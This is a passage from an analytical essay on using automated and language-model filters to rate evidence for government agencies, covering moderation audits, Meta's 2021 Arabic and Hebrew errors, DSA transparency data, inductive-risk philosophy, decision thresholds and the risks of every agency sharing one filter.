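| Amazon | 7% | 8% | 13% | 44% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 20% | 32% | 61% |
| Google | 39% | 58% | 50% | 77% |

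Perspective's error rate ranges from 1% to 42% depending on the material, so testing it only on long comments would have badly misled a buyer. Some groups fared much worse than these figures suggest. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were acceptable, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200.

To test whether the group words themselves were responsible, the researchers compared pairs of sentences that differed only in one word, such as the name of a minority instead of a majority. Any difference in score therefore had to come from that word. Most minority words raised the hate score, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. But words for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than "white" did.

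The researchers also read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged texts. Many were plain descriptions, neutral sentences that mentioned a group, or replies arguing against hate speech. The reliance on surface cues also led the services to miss between a third and three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen statements, which tend to avoid slurs. Words like "lucky" and "brave" made hateful sentences less likely to be flagged. Such a filter rejects sound material and accepts bad material for the same reason, so changing its threshold can't fix both errors.

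Some of the errors probably came from badly placed thresholds, which are easier to fix, because the services' scores separated hateful from acceptable texts better than their yes-or-no answers did. The labels were also imperfect. When the researchers reread the texts counted as wrongly flagged, they judged that between 2% and 13% of those flags, depending on the service, were correct. The services date from 2024, and newer language models, which are better at reading context, may have narrowed some of these gaps. But those models also learn from human text and human ratings.

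### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

Real moderation systems combine commercial services with staff, policies and lists of banned terms. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, published by the consultancy BSR in 2022, reviews how one such system worked during a crisis. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, commissioned the review and gave BSR access to internal data, staff and individual cases.

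BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of speakers of each language. Meta's systems also flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate before anyone reported them. BSR thought this was largely because Meta's policies incorporated legal duties concerning designated terrorist organisations, and because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta more often left up Hebrew posts that broke its rules than Arabic ones. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the violence.

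Poor coverage of a language can therefore lead to either kind of error, since a missing classifier lets harmful posts through and an inaccurate one removes acceptable posts. BSR suspected that the Arabic classifiers made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and that Meta had sent some posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. It hadn't established either cause, but listed both as possibilities for Meta to investigate.

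One of the worst errors was made by a worker at an outsourcing contractor, not by a classifier. The worker took terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a block list. Meta's platforms then hid the hashtag from search results, although people had been using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had entered that week. Users reported the block on 11 May, and Meta explained the error the next day.

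Errors also built up against individual users. Each wrongly removed post could add a "strike" to its author's account, and enough strikes made the author's other posts harder to find. Meta cancelled strikes when users appealed successfully, but those who didn't appeal kept them. Errors could build up in the same way in an evidence filter that rates sources by their record. If the filter wrongly rejects a source's first few reports, it will give later ones less weight, and rejecting those will seem to confirm the low rating.

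BSR published no error rates, and it noted that nobody knew what the right removal rate would have been in either language. Its review is good evidence that errors fell unevenly and that some arose from ordinary gaps in staffing and software, but it can't show how large the difference was. According to Lawfare, Meta agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part.

### What platforms report, and what appeals add

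The DSA was meant to supply the missing numbers. Since July 2025, large platforms have had to use a common template to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Trujillo and colleagues compiled the first results, which the platforms reported themselves. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% after rounding, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. YouTube reported an accuracy of 99% for users' content but a recall of 0.15%, so its software caught almost none of the violations. Accuracy is nearly useless here too, because most posts break no rules.

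Precision is more informative because it is the share of removals that were correct. Facebook reported taking about 172 million actions on its own initiative under its terms in those six months. If 4% of them were wrong, that would be about 7 million mistakes, although the published precision may not apply to every type of action.

None of this shows whose posts those were. The law requires accuracy figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all of them. X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Even complete figures would omit Arabic, which is not an official EU language, and all dialects. The public database can't show whose posts they were either, because it doesn't contain the posts themselves, and some of its entries are wrong. *When Transparency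 Falls Short* (2026) found duplicate records, and others that dated a post's moderation before its publication.

Since the DSA took effect, users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the European Commission reports that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Users can then go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that between April 2025 and March 2026 it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases in which it could review the content.

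That 59% combines two opposite errors. The centre disagreed with the platform in 52% of the nearly 600 cases about removed posts, and in 63% of the more than 2,100 cases about posts the platform left up. In over 7,000 further cases, mostly about suspended accounts, it ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content, so those rulings don't show who was right.

The 52% figure is also not the share of all removals that were wrong, because people appeal when they think they have a case, and most never appeal. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) explain in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, that the number of genuine reversals is a minimum for the number of wrong removals, since each one is a removal the platform admits was wrong. If a platform removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals, at least 4.7% were wrong,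 regardless of who appealed. If the company had promised an error rate of no more than 3%, it missed its target. This would be false only if more than 36% of the reversals were not real admissions of error, for example because the platform restored a post as a goodwill gesture.

The number of errors found through appeals can be far below the true number, and the gap is probably largest for people whose posts the software reads worst. Appeals Centre Europe's form has to be filled in in one of seven languages, and Slovak isn't one of them. The centre received many Slovak posts only because an organisation called digiQ submitted disputes about hate speech that platforms had left up. The centre disagreed with the platforms in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed. Most were in Slovak, and the posts had either escaped the automated filters or never been assessed. digiQ chose the cases, so 84% isn't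 an error rate for Slovak, but without them there would have been hardly any sign of a problem.

Appeals also miss errors that everyone in the system shares, and these errors can make the system look better. Agarwal and colleagues note that if the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all apply the same wrong interpretation of a policy, measured precision rises and reversals fall.

### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

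A filter can also wrongly reject material by correctly applying a mistaken rule. On 8 February 2021 Facebook added several claims to the list of those it would remove from Facebook and Instagram, including the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It could also remove accounts that kept sharing them. Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president for integrity, announced the change in an addition to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020). He called the claims "debunked" and said that Facebook had consulted leading health organisations, including WHO, but didn't say which organisation had advised on which claim.

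On 26 May, 107 days later, Facebook dropped its ban on claims that the virus was man-made, citing "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts. Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) noted that the change came as President Biden ordered a new inquiry into the virus's origins.

Little had happened in between to reopen a settled question. At the request of WHO's member states, a joint team of international and Chinese experts studied the virus's origins in China in January and February 2021 and published its report in March. Facebook had therefore classed the claim as debunked before the main international investigation had reported.

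Internal emails suggest that scientific advice wasn't the only reason for the rule. *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a staff report from the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee, quotes a Facebook employee who explained in July 2021 that the company had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more" and added, "We shouldn't have done it." The report presents this as government coercion, but it also says that Facebook removed claims about the virus's origin pre-emptively and later realised that the White House cared mainly about vaccines.

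The episode doesn't show that the virus was man-made. A panel of 27 experts, whose findings WHO (2025) released that June, concluded that the weight of the available evidence pointed to natural spread from animals. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that all hypotheses, including a laboratory leak, still had to stay open. But a leak wouldn't mean the virus was man-made, since a natural virus can escape from a laboratory. Health Policy Watch reported that the panel treated deliberate manipulation as a separate hypothesis and found it "largely unsupported". Facebook's staff blurred the distinction, and one email in the committee's report described the removed claim as the lab leak theory. Official bodies still disagree about the origin, and the White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true one.

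A filter that follows official consensus will be right about most of what it rejects. The same announcement also banned the claims that vaccines cause autism and that they don't work, and those claims are still false. The filter's mistakes will tend to come on new questions, where authorities have taken a position before the evidence is in, and those are the questions on which a government facing a new threat needs dissenting evidence.

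An accuracy audit wouldn't have caught this mistake. Agarwal and colleagues define a wrong removal as one that departs from the platform's own policy. By that standard, until 26 May, Facebook was correct to remove any post that called the virus man-made. An agency that measured its filter against official positions would miss the same kind of mistake.

Warning labels are milder than removal, but they can have much the same effect. In March 2020 Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts based on some 4,000 fact-checking articles, an average of 10,000 posts per article, because its software looked for copies of each debunked story. By Facebook's own figures, people who saw a warning didn't go on to view the post 95% of the time. A single mistaken verdict could therefore keep most people from viewing thousands of posts.

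### Human moderators

Human moderators are inconsistent and biased too, as defenders of automation can point out. A person blocked #AlAqsa, and people wrote Facebook's rule about the origin of the virus. Research reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues found stereotyping among human moderators, which can pass into the labels that train the software. The two coders in Hartmann and colleagues' own study agreed only moderately, even after discussing cases together. Their agreement was about 0.6 out of 1 after allowing for chance, excluding the texts one of them had marked as unsure.

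It is harder to say whether moderators or software do worse, because none of these audits gave both the same posts and compared their errors group by group. The DSA database doesn't help, because platforms record automation in incompatible ways. X, for example, marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it made many of them almost instantly.

Software has one clear advantage over human moderators: auditors can test it as often as they like. Hartmann and colleagues could change one word in thousands of sentences and see how the score moved. Nobody could run that test on a moderation team without its members noticing. A biased classifier may therefore be easier to expose than a biased team, if outsiders get access to it.

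### Dialect speakers, dissenters and informal witnesses

Similar errors in an evidence filter seem most likely for reports from regions where people speak a minority language. There is less text in these languages, fewer reviewers can read it, and a general test of the filter will include little of it. Whether the filter wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects these reports depends on how it handles uncertain cases. Moderation systems usually leave up posts they can't read, as platforms did with much of the Slovak hate speech, but an evidence filter that passes only confirmed reports would discard any it can't read.

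Scientists who disagree with an official position face a different risk. A filter that matches claims against a list of debunked ones will treat a virologist with new data and a conspiracy theorist alike if they make the same claim in the same words. It could also reject material that repeats a false claim to refute it or warn about it, such as an embassy cable quoting propaganda, much as the commercial services flagged replies to hate speech.

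Informal witnesses, like the village nurse whose badly written post fails a test of style, risk having their material wrongly rejected because of how they write. All five commercial services were most accurate on the dataset with the longest texts, so they may judge a formal report more accurately than a two-line text message.

Social media users can often see that material has been removed and complain, as they did within days when #AlAqsa vanished. These witnesses would mostly lack that safeguard. If they never learn that their reports were rejected, they can't appeal, so an evidence filter could reject many sound reports without any of those decisions being reversed.

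## The value judgments inside a credibility score

An evidence filter can't avoid both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, so somebody has to decide which are worse. That is a value judgment, because it depends on whom each error would harm and how badly. Philosophers of science have debated since the late 1940s whether experts can leave such judgments to other people, and most of their arguments also apply to software that scores evidence.

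### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the best-known version of the argument is older and comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It goes like this:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
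2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of doing science. In Rudner's example, we should want much more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

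This claim is stronger than saying that scientists have prejudices or study what interests them, because even a scientist with no prejudices would have to choose how much error to tolerate. Statisticians make this choice when they pick a significance level, such as the usual 5%. According to a textbook that Rudner quoted, the common levels had no rigid theoretical justification.

For an evidence filter, the hypothesis is "this report is reliable". The first premise is easier to defend for a filter than for scientists, because filtering means rejecting or demoting some reports.

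*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) holds that values can affect how much evidence to demand but can't count as evidence. A health ministry would be justified in keeping a weak report of an outbreak because missing a real one would be terrible, but not in marking down a strong report because an outbreak would embarrass the minister.

### Can the filter just report a probability?

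Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. He argued that scientists should work out how probable a hypothesis is and leave it to others to act on it. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would make it wrong for the vet.

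This is a good argument against a government-wide filter that gives yes-or-no verdicts, because ministries differ in the same way the doctor and the vet do. It also suggests a better design, in which the filter supplies a probability and each agency sets its own threshold.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He wrote that announcing a probability of 0.4 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.4, so the scientist still has to make a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't "accept" hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also conceded that his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability.

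Rudner's point matters in practice because somebody has to decide that a filter's probabilities are good enough before anyone uses it, and that decision depends on what would happen if they weren't. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a contest in which researchers tried to predict people's life outcomes. Society could lose useful policies if people wrongly concluded from the scores that such outcomes are hard to predict, and governments could waste money and harm the people they meant to help if the outcomes were wrongly thought easy to predict.

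Douglas adds that scientists take risks long before they have a result to report, and that the people who use the result never hear about those risks. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Regulators relied heavily on the study. Pathologists have examined its slides of rat livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In a 1990 review requested by the paper industry, seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the slides and settled it by majority vote. The State of Maine relaxed its rules afterwards.

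A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless may make dioxin look safer than it is, and one who classes them all as cancer may make it look more dangerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have fully solved the problem, because the higher doses left visible signs of liver damage on the slides.

The examples that developers use to train a filter contain borderline cases too. Suppose people labelling 100 similar reports find 50 clearly sound, 30 clearly unreliable and 20 doubtful. If they label the doubtful ones sound, the software will learn to give such reports an unreliability score of about 0.3. If they label them unreliable, it will learn to give about 0.5. An official who sees a score of 0.5 cannot tell that 0.2 of it comes from the decision to label doubtful reports unreliable.

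So the argument still partly applies to a filter that outputs scores. Jeffrey's proposal works when the people who act can look at the probability of each item and decide for themselves, but nobody can do that with 80,000 articles a day. Someone has to turn the scores into a shorter list by setting a threshold or ranking the items. Agencies can make that choice themselves, since the technology doesn't require a supplier or a central office to do it.

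### Where the threshold should be

Jeffrey used a standard rule for decisions under uncertainty, which is to weight the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. For a filter, let p be the probability that an item is unreliable, R the harm from a wrong rejection and A the harm from a wrong acceptance, with zero harm from correct decisions.

Keeping the item does harm only if it is unreliable, so the expected cost is pA. Rejecting it does harm only if it is sound, so the expected cost is (1 − p)R. The filter should reject the item when keeping it would cost more:

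pA > (1 − p)R

Adding pR to both sides gives p(R + A) > R, and so:

reject when p > R / (R + A)

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so an agency has to say roughly how many times worse a missed outbreak would be than a false alarm, but it doesn't have to put a price on either.

Suppose two items each have a 0.4 probability of being unreliable. One is a message about unexplained deaths in a remote district, and missing a real outbreak would be nine times worse than investigating a false alarm. The other is a leaked document that may be a forgery, and acting on a forgery would be nine times worse than disregarding a genuine document.

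| Item | R | A | Threshold | Expected cost of keeping | Expected cost of rejecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak warning | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5.4 | Keep |
| Leaked document | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.6 | Reject |

With separate thresholds, the total expected cost is 1.0, assuming one unit of cost means the same for both items. A single threshold has to treat the items alike. If it is above 0.4, the filter keeps both, at a cost of 4.0. If it is below 0.4, the filter rejects both, at a cost of 6.0. A single threshold for all agencies therefore imposes the same trade-off on all of them, and that trade-off will be badly wrong for some. A central filter could avoid this by using a different threshold for each agency or type of decision, but somebody would have to work out what those thresholds should be.

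A threshold of 0.5 treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, though it looks neutral. Choosing a filter by its accuracy does the same, because accuracy gives every error equal weight. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) discusses an algorithm that predicts prostate cancer whenever its estimated probability reaches 0.5. The paper suggests that a 75% probability of terminal cancer could call for more tests, or more reliable ones, than a 75% probability of flu.

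Auditors can also use the formula in reverse, starting from a threshold and working out the value judgment behind it. A threshold of 0.2 implies that a wrong acceptance is four times as bad as a wrong rejection, and an agency can then ask whether anyone intended that ratio.

The formula leaves out some things that matter in practice, such as the time it takes to read an item. If that time counts as a loss of c whether or not the item is sound, the threshold falls to (R − c) / (R + A). For the outbreak warning, a loss of 1 lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8.

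Another is the option of checking, as when WHO's analysts send a signal for verification. A conclusive check would be worth making if the loss from making it were less than 0.4 for the outbreak warning or 0.6 for the document, which are the expected losses from the best decision without it.

Finally, the formula works only if p is a real probability, so that, for example, about 40% of the items scored 0.4 turn out to be unreliable. A language model's stated confidence may not meet this condition, or may meet it for some groups and not others. If a filter overestimates p for reports in a regional dialect, those reports face a stricter test than others, even though the official threshold is the same.

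### Whose verdicts count as correct

The score itself depends on a reference standard, the set of verdicts that developers treat as correct when they train or test a filter. Yee (2023), in *Machine learning, misinformation, and citizen science*, looked at where these verdicts came from in four studies of misinformation:

- A study of Twitter around the 2016 US election used lists of unreliable sources compiled by outside organisations.
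- A study of rumours after Chile's 2010 earthquake used paid online workers.
- A classifier for climate change denial used 30 volunteers from the team behind one website, Skeptical Science.
- A detector of fake images on Weibo, a Chinese social network, took its labels partly from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

Classifiers like these often score above 90%, but the scores measure agreement with the chosen labels. A classifier that scored 95% against Xinhua's labels would be very good at predicting what Xinhua would say. Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues make the general point in *Addressing contingency in algorithmic misinformation detection* that developers have to take a stance on which sources of "truth" are authoritative, and that technical papers rarely discuss this choice.

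Yee concludes that misinformation is an inherently value-laden concept and that the public should have more say in how developers define it. The choice of rater may matter less than this suggests for some material. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* reports that different sets of ratings for news websites largely agree. This agreement is reassuring, although raters who share professional standards could also overlook the same problems.

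The ratings also involve choices. NewsGuard, whose ratings appeared in the fact-checking tests, scores each site out of 100 on nine criteria with different weights. Researchers have generally counted sites scoring below 60 as unreliable. Some criteria concern transparency, so a site can lose points without publishing anything false.

### How models rate news outlets

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' judgments of news outlets with NewsGuard's ratings. The researchers gave each model the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable".

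The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets, but some agreed much less often on the reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35% of the 1,188 reliable outlets and GPT-4o mini rejected 32%, while the other four rejected substantially fewer. Nobody had set a threshold in this test. Each model had its own balance between accepting unreliable outlets and rejecting reliable ones, and an agency that bought the model would get that balance too.

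The errors also varied with outlets' political leaning. Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones, whose reliability they tended to overestimate. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so a model may penalise legitimate conservative journalism for using some of the same words. They don't think the pattern shows partisanship. When the models picked out the homepage terms that had decided their verdicts, "trump", "biden" and "deep state" came up often for outlets they called unreliable.

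This is an error relative to NewsGuard's ratings, so it would look different if those ratings were too lenient or too harsh towards one side. But it fits with the left-leaning citations in the fact-checking tests. Whatever the cause, an accurate report in a conservative newspaper would start at a disadvantage.

Much of a rating seems to come from the outlet's reputation. When the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash only a web address, its F1 score was 0.78, compared with 0.86 with the homepage text. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. Going by reputation is often sensible, but a new outlet or a village newsletter has no reputation for the model to learn.

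The researchers also asked 50 people without expert training, and software built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate Italian news sites by the same procedure. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 sites that both could assess, the software rejected 77% of those that people had called reliable. The people's verdicts hardly matched NewsGuard's, so this disagreement doesn't show that the people were right.

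But the two groups also ranked the criteria differently. Both put factual accuracy first. The software usually ranked transparency about ownership in its top three, while people often ranked it last and cared more about tone and writing. Either ranking can do harm. The software's may penalize a newsletter in a dictatorship that hides its owners for good reason, and the people's may penalize an honest witness who writes badly.

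### Government sources, newspapers and individuals

Weighting sources matters most when they contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, handle such contradictions. They built 7,440 pairs of descriptions of fictional people, places, organisations and other things. The descriptions in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were plausible.

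Each model first chose between the two versions with no sources given. The researchers then attributed the versions to invented sources, such as the civil registry of a fictional town or a random username, and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. If the probability of choosing one version rose from 50% to 62%, the effect of the sources was 12 percentage points. The researchers presented every pair in both orders because models often favour the first or last option.

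Overall, the models ranked government sources first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users below them. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Agreement between the models' rankings averaged 0.74, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The models came from four developers, so this looks like a widely shared tendency rather than one company's policy. The models also gave more weight to newspapers with a larger circulation and to users with more followers.

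When the researchers showed the same social media user's version twice, the ranking reversed: every model favoured that version over the government's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when they attributed the two copies to different users, but only 6 points when they showed the text once and named both users as its source.

A second copy of the same account adds no evidence, unlike a second independent witness, yet the copy accounted for most of the effect. News agencies' stories appear on hundreds of websites, so a filter with this weakness could count one source as many even if nobody were trying to influence it.

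Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider credibility worked better, reducing the effect by up to 79%.

An agency can't find out how a model weighs sources just by asking it, either. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answer significantly contradicted the model's choices between conflicting facts.

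The experiment was artificial because the models had to answer at once, without reasoning, and the source was the only clue to which version was right. Choosing the civil registry's version is reasonable in that setting. Most of the models were also from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones that reason before answering may handle repetition better. Still, the experiment shows that these models had a ranking of sources that no user had asked for.

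### Missing evidence

A filter also has to handle information missing from an item. Every model in that experiment gave more weight to a version with a named source than to one labelled "No source available", even when the named source was a random username. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, although they had no good basis for an answer.

Missing information can be real evidence, but how much it proves depends on why it is missing. Say that 5% of incoming reports are unreliable, and that 60% of the unreliable ones and 20% of the sound ones are anonymous. Then the probability that an anonymous report is unreliable is:

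(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.14

That is enough to reject it under the leaked document's threshold of 0.1. But in a region where nearly everyone who talks to outsiders hides their name for safety, anonymity is equally common among sound and unreliable reports, so it is not evidence of unreliability and the probability stays at 0.05. A filter trained on the first group would wrongly reject anonymous reports from the second.

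Whether anonymity predicts unreliability is a factual question, but the data to answer it will often be missing for a new region or threat. The developers then have to assume something, and their choice involves a value judgment. By Douglas's argument, they should consider who will be harmed if they are wrong.

### What a document is about

At the briefing stage, a model influences officials by what it puts in a summary. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) compares how commercial models read policy documents. The researchers gave each model the same checklist and had it divide its attention between national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, competition law and economic resilience. They started with 91 policies, then checked the results on 883 more documents.

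One document was the Biden administration's rule on which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems. When given a simple question, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all classified it as a national security policy. When given the checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still classified it mainly as an export control.

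Similar differences appeared across the collection. Grok typically put more than 70% of the weight on a single dimension, and more than 80% over a third of the time. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise that a policy had several goals. Like Grok, the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi often gave a dimension no weight.

Carvão and colleagues can't say whether the differences come from training, product design, hidden instructions or chance, and they warn that an update could change them. Spreading weight across more purposes isn't necessarily better, since some policies have one main purpose. The comparison with expert-informed rubrics depends on the experts' judgment, just as the outlet ratings depend on NewsGuard's. But an official who read only Grok's account of the export rule would not have learned that the rule included audits. If an agency changed supplier,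 what its officials notice could change without anyone deciding that it should.

### When deference to government becomes circular

Favouring institutions is often good use of evidence. A civil registry has birth records that a random user lacks, so a filter that gave them equal weight would make more mistakes. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but they add that interest groups can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official account.

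*Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) sets out a framework for identifying injustices of this kind. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes it, an epistemic injustice occurs when a system "systematically and unduly" rates some sources of evidence as less credible than others. A lower rating is undue if it reflects only the source's status, but not if that kind of source has a worse record on that kind of claim.

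A source's track record has to be specific to the subject. In a 1951 experiment that Schuster and colleagues cite, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that newspapers outrank individuals would have wrongly put *Pravda* first. A health ministry may be the best source on how many hospital beds a province has, but a poor one on whether it reacted too slowly to an outbreak.

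A government's own filter poses a further danger because the government's statements may rest on evidence the filter has already selected. Suppose a ministry reads the reports that got through, decides that an outbreak is 80% likely to be over, and publishes a statement saying so. The filter then treats the statement as new evidence, four times as likely to appear if the outbreak is over as if it isn't. The odds that it is over rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and the probability from 80% to 94%, although nobody has learned anything new about the outbreak. The filter is now less likely to accept a nurse's report of new cases, and if it rejects the report, the ministry's next statement will be even more confident.

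Favouring government sources is circular when an official claim rests on what the filter let through, or when the evidence being rated is about whether that claim is true. It isn't circular when the government's information came from somewhere else, such as a laboratory's test results or a register of deaths. To tell these cases apart and avoid counting the same reports twice, the filter would need a record of where the information in each official statement came from. Reports that contradict an official claim would also need a rating that doesn't depend on how well they agree with it.

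## What changes when every agency shares the same filter

Suppose ten agencies receive the same 1,000 reliable reports, and each agency's filter wrongly rejects 5% of them. Each agency loses 50 reports whether they all share one filter or each use a different one, so an auditor who compared average error rates would see no difference.

With a shared filter, all ten agencies lose the same 50 reports, and nobody in government reads any of them. If the agencies use ten separate filters that make their errors independently, each still loses about 50, but the chance that all ten reject a given report is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion, so practically every report reaches somebody.

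With independent filters, though, about 40% of the reports would be missed by at least one of the ten agencies, compared with 5% under a shared filter. The better arrangement therefore depends on how many agencies need to see a report.

| What the government needs | Chance with a shared filter | Chance with ten independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agency reads the report | 95% | almost 100% |
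| One particular agency reads it | 95% | 95% |
| All ten agencies read it | 95% | 60% |

The first sign of an outbreak belongs in the top row, provided that whoever reads it tells the others. If the finance ministry's filter keeps the report and the health ministry's rejects it, nobody will act on it unless the finance ministry passes it on. A warning about a flaw in software that all ten agencies use belongs in the bottom row, where a shared filter does much better.

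The comparison reverses for forgeries, which are more likely to fool at least one agency when the filters are independent. If each filter wrongly accepts 10% of forgeries, a given forgery has a 10% chance of getting past a shared filter and a 65% chance of getting past at least one of ten independent filters. But a forgery that gets past the shared filter fools all ten agencies, while a typical forgery facing independent filters fools one.

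### Majority votes and the Condorcet jury theorem

Agencies could also pool their judgments. Suppose five judges, human or machine, assess every report, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when three, four or five of them happen to err together:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If the five judges are copies of one model, they always err together, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single judge.

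The general result is the Condorcet jury theorem. If everyone in a group answering a yes-or-no question has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

Both conditions matter. If each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of a bigger group is even more likely to be wrong. Judges who are good on average can still be this bad on some reports. Say that 10% of reports are hard, perhaps because they are in a dialect that every model reads badly. Each judge is wrong on 55% of the hard reports and 5% of the others, so its overall error rate is still 10%. Even though no judge copies another, the majority is now wrong about 6% of the time, seven times as often as before, because it gets 59% of the hard reports wrong.

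A correlation, r, measures how far errors coincide. It is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together. If each judge gives a score whose error has variance v, the average of n scores has an error variance of

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

Independent judges would have a variance of v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is really worth:

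effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five judges and an r of 0.6, the effective number is about 1.5. In the example with the hard reports, r is 0.25, so the five judges are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many judges are added. At an r of 0.6, even a hundred judges would be worth less than two independent ones. The formula is exact for averaged scores but only a rough guide for votes.

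An agency can work out r from any test with known answers. If two filters have the same error rate e, and both are wrong on a share b of the items, then

r = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e))

If two filters each make errors on 10% of items, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of items. If both are wrong on 6.4%, the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.6.

### A better algorithm, worse decisions

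The argument so far assumes that the shared filter is no more accurate than the ones it replaces, but a central office would presumably buy a better one. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a more accurate algorithm does not always make everyone better off, even if nothing unusual ever happens to the algorithm.

In their model, two firms hire one candidate each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking if both use it. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

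Suppose two agencies each have time to investigate one more report, and the agency that chooses second must pick a different report from the first. There are three reports, worth 10, 6 and 2. An agency's own staff rank them correctly 80% of the time, and otherwise misread the best report and put it last. The shared algorithm makes that mistake only 6% of the time.

If both agencies use the algorithm, they miss the best report whenever the algorithm misreads it, which is 6% of the time. If both rely on their own staff, they miss it only when both teams misread it, which is 20% of 20%, or 4%. The two reports they investigate are worth 15.52 on average with the algorithm and 15.68 without it.

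Left to themselves, though, both agencies would choose the algorithm. This table gives the average value of the report that one agency gets:

| | Other agency uses its own staff | Other agency uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own staff | 7.84 | 7.67 |
| Uses the algorithm | 8.23 | 7.76 |

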